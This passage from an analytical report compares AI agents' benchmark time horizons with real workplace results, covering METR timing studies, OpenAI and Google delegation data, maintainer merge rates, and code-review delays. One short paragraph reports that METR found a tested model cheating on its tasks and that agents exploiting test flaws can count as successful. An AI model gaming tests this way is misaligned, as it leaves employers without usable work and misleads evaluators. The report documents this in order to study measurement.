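The gap between insiders and newcomers may shrink on longer tasks. METR's comparison was unusual because the maintainers brought knowledge built up over a long time to jobs of a few minutes. On a month-long task, a newcomer has an insider's knowledge by the later weeks. A competent engineer seems unlikely to need 5 to 18 months for a job that takes an insider one month. Two months seems more realistic, or perhaps six in a very difficult field.

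The gap could last if newcomers have to keep learning throughout a project. Each new part of a large project has its own history, and a newcomer's poor design choice in the first week can add days of work in the fourth. Some of the gap may also come from skill, since an engineer who has written compilers for ten years will probably stay ahead of one who hasn't, however long the task.

METR's four pairs of times are better explained by contractors needing a fixed amount of extra time than by a constant ratio. The contractors took 69 to 93 minutes on the items that took maintainers 5 minutes (14 to 19 times as long), and just under two hours on the one that took 20 minutes (5.7 times as long). Adding 80 minutes to each maintainer's time predicts 85 minutes and 100 minutes. Multiplying by 12, roughly the average of the four ratios, predicts one hour and four hours.

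This result depends entirely on issue 8, the one with the quarter-mark solution. Contractors would produce the same pattern if they stopped after an hour or two, whatever state the work was in.

A mixture of the two models also fits. A straight line through the average of the three short items and issue 8 gives a newcomer 70 minutes of learning plus 2.1 minutes for every minute the maintainer needs. On a 40-hour task, the newcomer would then take about 87 hours, or 2.2 times as long. If the newcomer instead needed a fixed 80 extra minutes, they would take only 3% longer than the maintainer. The same four numbers support both answers because they provide little evidence about anything longer than 20 minutes.

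The time labels in SWE-bench Verified are annotators' guesses at how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. METR checked some of these labels by timing contractors. On four problems labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, about 8 times the 3.9 minutes that METR assigned to that label. On two problems labelled 1 to 4 hours, they averaged 132 minutes, 1.1 times the assigned 120.

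The insider's times in this comparison are guesses, so the gap may not shrink as it appears to. The 3.9 minutes is also only the midpoint of the range the label covers. If an insider needed the full 15 minutes for the short problems, the ratio would be 2.2.

Onboarding times give a rough upper limit on how much longer a newcomer takes than an insider on very long tasks. If a month-long task first required one to two months of full onboarding, a newcomer would need two to three times as long as an insider. For tasks that take weeks, a ratio between 1 and 3 is therefore a more reasonable guess than 5 to 18.

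### What would settle it

The direct test is to time newcomers and insiders on the same tasks at several lengths, such as 10 minutes, 4 hours and 40 hours. A constant difference between their times would support the fixed-overhead model, and a constant ratio would support the proportional one. METR came close to having such data. For the 235-minute part of issue 9, a fixed overhead of 80 minutes predicts a contractor time of about 5 hours, the mixture predicts 9.5 hours, and a constant ratio of 12 predicts 47 hours. Even a few successful attempts at that part would have been enough to distinguish these predictions.

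Researchers could also give one contractor several tasks in a row from the same repository. The gap in speed between the contractor and someone who already knows the work should narrow after the first task or two if it comes from missing knowledge, and persist if it comes from skill. This would be cheaper than hiring a new person for every task, and it would show how much of what the contractor learns on one task carries over to the next.

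Such data are harder to collect than they were in 2025. The essay *cyborg evals* argues that engineers who are used to AI are now slower without it than engineers were before language models existed. In its hypothetical example, a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 now takes 20. It also cites METR's finding that 30% to 50% of surveyed developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. A study that let everyone use AI would avoid this problem, but it would measure a different gap because the AI would do some of the newcomer's reading.

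### Could an agent skip the onboarding?

Samuel Albanie, commenting on the METR paper, treats the gap as a reason to expect faster progress. He uses a factor of about 10 as a rule of thumb and attributes most of it to onboarding, which a contractor has to do during the task itself. Maintainers have already done it, and the time they spent is spread over many tasks.

Albanie argues that models take in information much faster than people, but agents do not get what new staff get: chat threads, emails, plans, conversation transcripts, related issues, and records of earlier work on the same server. He calls this unused information a "context overhang". Once companies make it available, he expects agents to gain most of the benefits of onboarding, and perhaps more than any employee could, because an agent could take in 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads. METR's suite consists of low-context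 tasks, on which prior knowledge of the project helps little, but many valuable long tasks are high-context. Albanie therefore predicted a sharp rise in time horizons above METR's trend, followed by a smoother rise.

The size of that rise depends on whether the gap between newcomers and maintainers shrinks as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent with full access to a project's records can do a task that takes a maintainer 1 hour. If a newcomer always needs 6 hours to learn the project, the task would count as 7 hours by baseline time, a gain of nearly three doublings. For an agent that can do a maintainer's 40-hour task, the same access would turn 40 hours into 46, a gain of a fifth of a doubling. If the fixed-cost model is roughly right, the overhang is largest for agents with short horizons, and the best agents of 2026 are well past that stage. Under the proportional model, the overhang would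 be the same number of doublings at any task length.

Albanie also assumes that an agent given the records will use them well, but agents' trouble with very long inputs is evidence against this. METR's horizons have grown rapidly since he wrote, but that growth doesn't show whether agents can use such records, because METR's tasks include no company emails to read. A better test would be to run the same agent on the same real issues with and without the project's records.

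### Contractor or colleague?

METR times contractors to make the comparison fair. The agent starts with no memory of the project, so the person should also start with none, and because the tasks are self-contained, neither lacks important context. This approach seems right for measuring what a model can do without prior knowledge of a project. The match is not exact, because the agent knows more tools than the contractor and, unlike the agent, the contractor will still remember the project the next day.

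*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that most software development is high-context, so a forecast of when AI will automate programming jobs should compare AI with people who know their projects. It argues that METR's low-context tasks make the problem worse by removing the situations in which people have an advantage. The essay calls for tasks with as much context as an ordinary job, timed with baseliners who already know that context.

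An agent saves less time for an employer whose staff already know the code. METR's maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to review a solution, so if a maintainer could fix an issue in 5 minutes, an agent saves at most about a minute and a half. If half of the agent's attempts fail, the maintainer spends 7 minutes on review for each good fix, longer than the fix itself would take. Easy issues were generally quicker to review, so the real figures would be somewhat better. But if the maintainer has left and the alternative is a contractor who needs 81 minutes, the same agent saves over an hour.

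The agent should therefore be compared with whoever would otherwise do the work. If a real job takes a contractor 8 hours, a colleague who knows the project might need 48 minutes if they are ten times faster, 2 hours if the contractor spends 6 hours learning the project, or 6 hours 40 minutes if that learning takes 80 minutes. METR's tasks need so little context that an insider would gain less on them, so dividing a published horizon by 10 does not give the agent's horizon in employee hours.

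## How long are the real tasks that agents complete at work?

Benchmark makers choose tasks they can grade and set the rules for success in advance. At work, people give agents whatever needs doing and then decide whether they can use the result. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that agents reliably complete much shorter tasks there than one would expect from METR's chart. By contrast, a large study of office work found that models succeeded at half of week-long tasks by late 2025. Much of the disagreement comes from how each source defines success.

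### OpenAI's delegated tasks

In its September 2026 post, OpenAI described how it tracks whether agents succeed at the work its researchers give them. An AI agent classifies each task as a success or failure when it can find out how the task ended. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a human would take, but nobody times a person doing them. OpenAI does not specify whether the human is a newcomer or a colleague who knows the code.

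"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The data cover most of their agent use. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could greatly affect the success rate. For example, if the classifier can determine the outcome of 60 tasks out of 100, and agents succeeded at 46% of those, the success rate on all 100 could be anything from 28% to 68%.

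Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks still involved at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) described these as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but the hours are the estimated time a human would need, and an agent may have finished some of the tasks in minutes.

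OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November, with success rates for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures in the first two rows below. The other two rows come from drawing METR's curve through those figures, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
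|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success, 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Success rose by almost as many percentage points on the longer tasks as on the shorter ones, so the curve became flatter and the gap between the two horizons widened. The 80% figures are also sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because they are extrapolated far below two hours, where these data begin. If October's 35% had been 32%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes.

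Agents complete many more tasks when people help. If interventions were as common in October as in the September data, and both posts count success in the same way, agents would have completed over 70% of the 4-to-8-hour tasks, counting those done alone and those done with help. This helps explain why the September post could say that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which the company defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that fails most day-long tasks when working alone could still meet that definition if someone corrects it along the way.

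### What people choose to delegate

The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. The change in mix could have a large effect because success rates vary widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

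If researchers delegated only these two types of task, and monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September data show that monitoring took up notably more agent output in August than in January, but not how much of that growth fell within the 2-to-4-hour or 4-to-8-hour bands. We therefore can't tell from these data how much of the increase in success rate to subtract.

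Monitoring also makes the hours hard to interpret. Someone who watches a training run for four hours may spend most of that time waiting, and several people could take turns. METR would probably not count this as a four-hour task, because it requires little continuous reasoning.

Changes in what researchers delegate could also hide progress. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hold the success rate down.

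In either case, the percentages apply only to work that someone chose to give to an agent. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, summarises the result as agents completing 46% of "multi-hour research jobs", which readers could take to mean nearly half of all such jobs at OpenAI. If a researcher delegates one job in ten and gets good results half the time, agents have successfully done only 5% of that researcher's jobs.

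Anthropic's measure is closer to that share. The Rundown AI reports that Claude was leading 26% of the company's work on developing AI by August, up from below 1% six months earlier. The measure weights each task by the working time it would take a person. To "lead" a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad prompt, with people supervising, and the ratings come partly from Claude itself. The 26% and OpenAI's 46% therefore measure different things, so neither can be used to check the other.

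Figures for the public describe the tasks people request. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated the task times from a random sample of 0.1% of users. Users count towards the 25.6% whether or not Codex completed the task.

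### Naam's comparison with the benchmark

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used the companies' data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He had already taken a sceptical view of rapid AI self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). By his comparison, the benchmark-based 80% horizon for the companies' own models is 33 times the internal 80% horizon at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

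He also compares both companies with the best model available anywhere on 1 September 2026. He gives that model a benchmark-based 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by the two bands above, so Naam's estimate appears consistent with OpenAI's data.

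The Google figure is based on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the company's October 2026 model. Other material from the launch may seem inconsistent with a 9-minute horizon. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's Chrome team used Argon to separate the core handling of webpages from an old folder of about 6 million lines of code, and finished months of restructuring in weeks. It also reports that Google's engineers submitted over 35% more agent-written code with Argon and had to reverse nearly a third fewer changes.

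These results are compatible because the 9 minutes refers to tasks that an agent completes four times out of five, while the months and weeks are calendar time for a team of engineers working with agents. The team could divide the job, check each piece and send the bad ones back. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development while humans remain involved, and that the whole process has not sped up significantly.

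Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. Benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, which favours clear-cut problems. He credits METR with recognising this, and cites the November update by Kinniment and colleagues as an effort to improve its tests.

### Objections to the 33-fold gap

Naam's larger ratios, 133 and 177, compare one company's model on a benchmark with other companies' models at work. He acknowledges in an addendum that Anthropic may be far ahead of the others. The ratios of 33 and 41 are the ones worth testing because they compare the same model on the benchmark and at work.

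*Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations, not direct METR measurements.* They come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score, and from the past relationship between that score and METR's horizons. If his smaller ratios use the same internal horizons of 12 and 9 minutes, the companies' own models have benchmark-based 80% horizons of 6 to 7 hours. Since 50% horizons are typically four to six times longer, OpenAI's 50% horizon would be about 26 to 40 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its older suite, and Naam's figures depend on the link between ECI and time horizons holding in that range. If the link overstates horizons by a factor of two, the ratio of 33 falls to about 16.

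*The ratio depends on the success threshold.* At 50%, those 26 to 40 hours are 12 to 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. The table above shows the same slow growth at 80% between March and October, but at 50% the horizon doubled about every five months, so someone who only needs an agent to succeed half the time would see no slowdown.

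*Some tasks are impossible.* A researcher may ask an agent to recover data that no longer exist, or to improve results using an idea that does not work. Naam's addendum covers this objection too. People have completed most of the tasks in METR's suite, but nobody knows what share of OpenAI's delegated tasks a person could have completed.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the tasks are impossible. An agent would then have to complete every possible task to reach an 80% success rate. Counting only the possible tasks, October's success rates become 57.5% and 44%. The implied 50% horizon rises to about 4 hours, and the 80% horizon rises from 16 to 44 minutes. March's 80% horizon becomes 19 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about six months instead of almost no growth. A modest share of impossible tasks would therefore remove most of the apparent stagnation and reduce the gap at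 the 80% threshold to about 9 times.

*The two sets of times may assume different levels of experience.* METR's times come from people new to the project. If OpenAI's model-estimated times are for an experienced colleague, they will be shorter than METR's for the same work. In METR's small experiment, contractors took about 80 minutes longer than maintainers on short jobs. Adding 80 minutes to OpenAI's 12-minute horizon makes it 92 minutes and cuts the gap from 33 times to about 4. The same adjustment narrows the gap much less at the 50% threshold, where 2 hours 13 minutes becomes 3 hours 33 minutes and the gap is still 7 to 11 times. Unfamiliarity with the project could account for most of the difference on short tasks, but probably not on longer ones.

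Random errors in the estimated times also flatten the curve, which shortens the 80% horizon. A model's estimates from a chat session are likely to have larger errors than METR's timings of real people.

Researchers may intervene because they have had a better idea or want to change the goal, rather than because the agent needs help. Such a task doesn't count as an unassisted success, even if the agent would have completed the original request. Benchmark runs don't have this problem because nobody interrupts the agent.

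However, at least one bias favours Naam. People presumably delegate jobs they expect agents to handle, so success on a random sample of researchers' work would probably be lower.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of a day or more does not mean an agent can be left alone with a day of real work. His multiplier is much less certain, because plausible corrections make it several times smaller. But even under the generous assumption about impossible tasks, the 50% horizon is only about 4 hours, or half a working day, on work that researchers chose to delegate. It would reach several days of unassisted work only if the estimated human times were far too short.

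### Passing the tests and being usable

The standard of success can change a horizon as much as the way time is measured. Most coding benchmarks run automatic tests on the agent's solution, but a maintainer also wants readable code that follows the project's rules.

METR first compared the two standards in 2025. In its *Research Update*, it gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each issue had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff then examined 15 of its solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that the projects could not accept any of them as they were.

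All four passing solutions had too few tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that someone would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a passing solution, about a third of the time the original work took. The agent had done something useful on these issues, but its score would be 38% if every passing solution counted and zero if only solutions that needed no repair did.

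The result also suggests that, on these issues, the agent's lack of insider context mattered less than the standard of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a benchmark horizon of about an hour. With a typical slope of 0.6, METR's formula predicts 44% success on a 1.3-hour task, close to the observed 38%. The 1.3 hours were the working time of people who knew the code. If a newcomer would have needed five times as long, the formula would predict only 17%. However, the sample is small, with a margin of 19 percentage points either way, and both projects make context easier to find by keeping their discussions public and documenting their code well.

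METR's reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and they knew that an agent had written the code. METR fixed both problems in a larger study in March 2026. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told who or what had written the code. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 had written it to resolve issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each pull request or ask for more work.

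Maintainers do not always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68 to adjust for this, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score across the models.

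Some rejected solutions had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem, despite passing the tests. The newer Anthropic models did better in part because more of their code met the maintainers' standards.

If the agent in the earlier example, with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, had a merge rate 24 points below its test score near that length, it would need to pass the tests 74% of the time to get half of its solutions merged. It does so on tasks of about 72 minutes, so its horizon would fall by a factor of 3.3. An 80% merge rate would require a test score of 104%, which is impossible, so the agent would have an 80% horizon only if the gap were smaller on easy tasks.

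If maintainers approve only 68% of changes that their own projects once accepted, a person working under the same rules would also miss an 80% threshold. Naam's comparison doesn't include a human score like this for the tasks at OpenAI and Google.

The study was harsh on the agents in giving them a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks that better prompting or a round of feedback could fix many of the faults, and does not treat the gap as a basic limit on what agents can do. The study was lenient in that the maintainers ignored missing tests, the fault that METR had found in every passing solution in 2025. The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, so the results are weak evidence about work that takes days.

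It is uncertain whether the gap is growing. Across all five models, merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. When METR counts only the models that were the best at their release, the difference is 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. All five models are now old, so the gap for late-2026 agents is unknown.

Even automatic scores can depend on judgement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time horizon tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR identified and treated those attempts. Depending on the scoring rules, an agent that exploits a flaw in a test may count as successful, even though it would leave an employer without usable work.

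### A study of ordinary workplace tasks

Software development is a small part of what people do at work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested language models on tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which excluded most purely physical work. They wrote two examples of each task, and five models from a pool of more than 40 answered each example.

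People with experience in the job then estimated how long the task takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9, as a manager would. A 7 means minimally sufficient without edits, an 8 means average quality, and a 9 means superior. The main analysis counts 7 or higher as success. The preliminary results include more than 17,000 ratings. Most of the tasks take a person between 20 minutes and 10 hours.

The best models succeeded at half of 3-to-4-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and half of one-week tasks in the third quarter of 2025. For comparison, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in that quarter. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks models complete half the time doubles every 3.8 months, compared with about 7 months in METR's long-run estimate.

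The doubling time is short because success depended little on task length, not because success rates rose rapidly. They grew by 8 to 11 percentage points a year. The slope b in METR's formula is typically around 0.6, but the slope in this study is only about 0.09 on the same scale. With a slope this flat, a small gain in quality produces a large increase in the estimated horizon. A rise from 50% to 65% success doubles the horizon once when the slope is 0.6, and more than six times when it is 0.09.

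The researchers found no statistically significant link between task length and model success in about three quarters of the job families. A time horizon is close to meaningless for such work, because knowing how long a task takes people barely helps an employer predict whether a model can do it.

The design may explain part of this. A report may take a person a week because writing is slow, while a model can produce the text in one go. A rater could also need hours to judge a long report carefully, so faults in long answers may be easier to miss. The durations are the raters' estimates, and errors in them would flatten the curve here too. None of the answers were used in a real office, where a colleague might find a fault a month later.

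The 50% horizon depends heavily on the quality standard. For all models and periods together, it is about 55 hours of human time if a rating of 7 (minimally sufficient) is good enough, but about 2 hours if the answer has to earn at least an 8 (average quality). If only a 9 counts, the models don't reach 50% success even on one-minute tasks.

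## Why does a project's calendar duration differ from its working hours?

A project's *effort* is the total working time it takes, measured in person-hours or person-months. Its *schedule*, or calendar duration, is the time from start to finish. Two people who each work eight hours a day can finish a project of 48 person-hours in three days. One person who can spare only two hours a day needs 24 working days, or almost five weeks.

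Baseline time and in-context time both measure effort, for one person working alone. Neither says when the work will be finished.

### What lengthens and shortens a schedule

Other duties lengthen a schedule, as they do for the person with two hours a day. Working in parallel can shorten it, but only if parts of the work can be done at the same time. For example, a job with four parts of five days each takes one person 20 days. If the parts are independent, four people can finish them in 5 days and might spend 2 more days fitting them together. The job then takes 7 days, although the effort rises from 20 person-days to 28. If each part depends on the one before, four people still need 20 days.

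Some steps take the same time however many people are available. For example, a model has to finish training before anyone can test it. Other steps have to wait for people outside the project, who have their own work to do.

METR's evaluations of new models involve several of these delays. METR runs an agent six times on each task, and the roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first have to set up access to the model, choose the software that connects it to its tools, and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. They often restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Several people then check the runs that look like cheating before METR calculates a time horizon. If all 1,000 runs finished instantly, a two-week evaluation would still take about 13 days.

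### COCOMO, a historical rule for whole projects

In 1981 the software engineer Barry Boehm published the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which estimates a project's effort and schedule from its size. For small teams doing familiar work, the basic version gives:

calendar months = 2.5 × (person-months)^0.38

Probert's lecture notes define COCOMO's person-month as 152 working hours, slightly less than the 167 that Kwa and colleagues use. Dividing effort by calendar duration gives the average number of full-time staff.

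| Effort | Calendar duration | Average full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person-month | 2.5 months | 0.4 |
| 10 person-months | 6.0 months | 1.7 |
| 100 person-months | 14.4 months | 7.0 |

A project that needs about 4.4 person-months of work also takes about 4.4 calendar months. Smaller projects take more calendar months than person-months because nobody works on them full time, while larger ones take fewer because several people work at once.

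The top row is an extrapolation, because Boehm fitted the model to 63 projects at TRW, an aerospace company, and the smallest had about 2,000 lines of code, or 5 person-months of work by COCOMO's formula. Code review records are better evidence that small jobs take more calendar time than working time.

According to the formula, a project with ten times the effort takes only 2.4 times as long. The formula compares large and small projects done by people, so it may not predict how much time agents would save on a large project. If agents cut a project's effort from 100 person-months to 10, the formula would predict a drop in duration from 14 months to 6. Six months would be too optimistic if the project still needed a large project's decisions and approvals. But a company can start a hundred agents much more easily than it can hire a hundred people, which could shorten the project.

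### How long code waits for review

Most companies and large open-source projects require someone other than the author to approve a change. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (Kudrjavets and Rastogi, 2023) collects guidelines and earlier studies on how fast reviewers should respond. Large companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft converged on a response time of about 24 hours. Open-source projects allow longer. Blender, a 3D graphics program, expects a reply within three working days, and Linux contributors may wait over a week at busy times.

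Code review times vary widely between companies. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) analysed about 9 million changes at Google from 2014 to 2016. The median review took under 4 hours, and the median change was only 24 lines. Meta (2022) reported that its median review took a few hours in early 2021, but that the slowest quarter of changes took about a day longer. *How we cut PR cycle time with AI code reviews*, an article by the software company Atlassian that promotes its own AI reviewer, reported that the company's median time to merge had risen above 3 days, with an average wait of 18 hours for the first comment.

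Research code can wait even longer for review. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) reports a survey in which many research software engineers waited 4 to 7 days for a first response. Most (84%) spent no more than 5 hours a week reviewing, so reviewers' other duties are one likely reason for the wait.

LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) breaks the process into phases, using data on 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. LinearB sells tools for measuring such teams. The table gives the longest time an organisation can take in each phase and still rank in the top 10%, 30% or 60%.

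| Phase | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (first commit to pull request) | 54 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| Review, up to the merge | 3 hours | 14 hours | 24 hours |
| Merge to release | 16 hours | 106 hours | 277 hours |
| Whole cycle | 25 hours | 72 hours | 161 hours |

LinearB ranks organisations separately for each phase, so the phase times in each column do not sum to the total cycle time. Still, 4 hours of coding compared with a 72-hour cycle suggests that writing a change usually takes a small part of the time before it reaches users. The coding phase is measured in clock time, so it includes nights and meetings. It leaves out any work before the first commit (the first saved version of the change).

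### What agents do to the queue

In LinearB's data, agents' changes wait longer for a reviewer than changes that people wrote without AI. The 75th-percentile wait is 1,055 minutes, or nearly 18 hours, for agents' changes, compared with 201 minutes for people's.

Studies of public projects seem to find the opposite. Among changes meant to make software run faster, *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found a median time to merge of 5 hours for agents and 19 hours for people. These medians cover only merged changes, and projects merged 54% of the agents' changes and 73% of the people's. Projects also merge many agent changes with no visible review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 58% of merged agent pull requests merged within six minutes of being opened, while those that received a review or comment took a median of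 2.2 hours. A short median therefore partly reflects how often projects skip the review step, although some developers may have checked the agent's work before opening the pull request.

The long waits in code review are for human reviewers. AI reviewers add little delay. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that they typically start within 1 to 5 minutes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. The number of pull requests eventually grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

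The researchers compared AI-authored changes with other changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the June announcement, AI-authored changes went from first commit to pull request about 3% faster but took 22% longer over the whole cycle. The AI-authored changes might have been harder in ways the size adjustment missed. Still, developers at this company roughly doubled their monthly output while their AI-authored changes took longer to finish, so higher monthly output doesn't necessarily mean that each change is finished sooner.

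Delays across the company peaked in 2025, when one change in ten took more than about 66 hours. They then fell, mainly because people reviewed a smaller share of changes (68%, down from 89%). Among changes that received written comments from a person, the slowest tenth still took over 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

A queue can grow quickly when work arrives faster than people can handle it. If 100 changes arrive each week and reviewers can handle 90, the backlog after 20 weeks is 200 changes, and a new one waits more than two weeks. This may have happened to GitHub's security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in software packages. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports that the median wait for a reviewed version rose from 0.4 days for advisories published in January 2026 to 41.4 days for those published in September. Advisories whose fixes involved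 coding agents followed the same trend, so quick fixes did not shorten their wait for review.

Companies can shorten the queue by automating some reviews. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes a system that approves low-risk changes without waiting for a person. The median review time for these changes was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. Low-risk changes would probably have been quicker to review anyway, so the system may account for only part of the difference. The paper also reports that the time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which cannot be literally true because a duration cannot fall by more than 100%.

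*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, arguing that agents now catch so many defects that human review is no longer worth the delay or the 10% to 15% of working hours that developers at large organisations spend on it. Data from He and colleagues provide some support, since the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise as human review declined. But few teams reverse a change because it is hard to maintain, and the maintainers in METR's 2026 study would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed automatic tests. Dropping human review would shorten schedules, but the loss of quality might take months to appear.

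### Planned durations are usually too short

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work ran late before. Psychologists call this the *planning fallacy*. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Their average forecast for the case where everything went badly was 49 days, which was still too short.

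Software projects overrun their estimated effort by about 30% on average, and surveys show no clear improvement over time. In LinearB's data, only the top 10% of organisations deliver more than 82% of the work they plan for a short development cycle, and the bottom 40% deliver less than 47%. Besides estimating poorly, teams may also fall short because urgent new work displaces planned work.

Experience with AI tools does not necessarily correct the error. Dubach notes in a blog post on AI and productivity that the developers in METR's 2025 trial took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

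This affects any comparison between a recorded time and an estimated one. When a company announces that agents helped finish "months" of work in weeks, the weeks are recorded, but the months are usually someone's guess at how long the project would have taken without agents. If the guess is too low, as the planning fallacy would suggest, the time saved is greater than the announcement implies. However, someone describing a tool's success has a reason to guess high.

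### Why a tenfold speed-up may save only a quarter of the time

A project might take 10 days, of which 3 are hands-on work and 7 are waiting. If an agent did the hands-on work ten times as fast, in 0.3 days, the project would still take 7.3 days, or 27% less. With an infinitely fast agent, it would take 7 days.

In general, if a share p of the original time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the new duration is

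new time = old time × (1 − p + p/s)

Speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, from an argument about the limits of parallel computers. Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the software development lifecycle. If that is about right, even instant coding would leave 65% to 75% of the time unchanged.

For small jobs, the share of calendar time spent working can be far lower. In the hypothetical bug fix at the start of this report, the maintainer works for 1 hour and the company merges the fix after 6 days. An agent that does the same work in 25 minutes saves 35 minutes out of 144 hours, or 0.4%.

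Changes in waiting time can matter as much as the agent's speed. In the 10-day project, cutting the 7 days of waiting by 35% would shorten the project by 2.45 days, almost as much as doing the work ten times faster. If the faster agents produced so many changes that the waiting grew by 39%, the project would take 10 days again.

The formula assumes that people keep organising the work in the same way, but they may not. Agents can try several designs at once or answer a reviewer's question overnight, and either could reduce the number of times a change goes back and forth. The 7.3 days is therefore an estimate for a team that speeds up one step and leaves the others unchanged.

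### Self-contained tasks and months of collaboration

METR's self-contained tasks leave out most of what makes a project's calendar duration longer than its working hours, such as waiting for a colleague to approve the plan or supply a missing part. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would handle collaborative projects that last months. An agent could be excellent at long solitary work and still fail to notice that a colleague's decision has made its plan obsolete, or spend days building on an assumption that one question would have corrected.

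Better benchmark scores don't necessarily reduce human work in proportion. In a note for METR, Kwa points out that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. To convert a time horizon into a research speed-up, he would want to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the agent, checking its output and coding by hand. Benchmark scores don't include these times, so researchers would need something like screen recordings or detailed usage logs.

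The length of a collaborative project can mean either its calendar duration or the total work involved. COCOMO's 100 person-month project takes seven people about 14 months. One person working alone would need more than eight years, ignoring any time saved on coordination. Someone who calls this a "14-month project" and looks for an agent with a 14-month time horizon therefore underestimates the effort by a factor of about seven. For the six-day bug fix, calendar time overstates the effort, because the fix takes only one hour of work.

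## How long do agents run, and what does a long run show?

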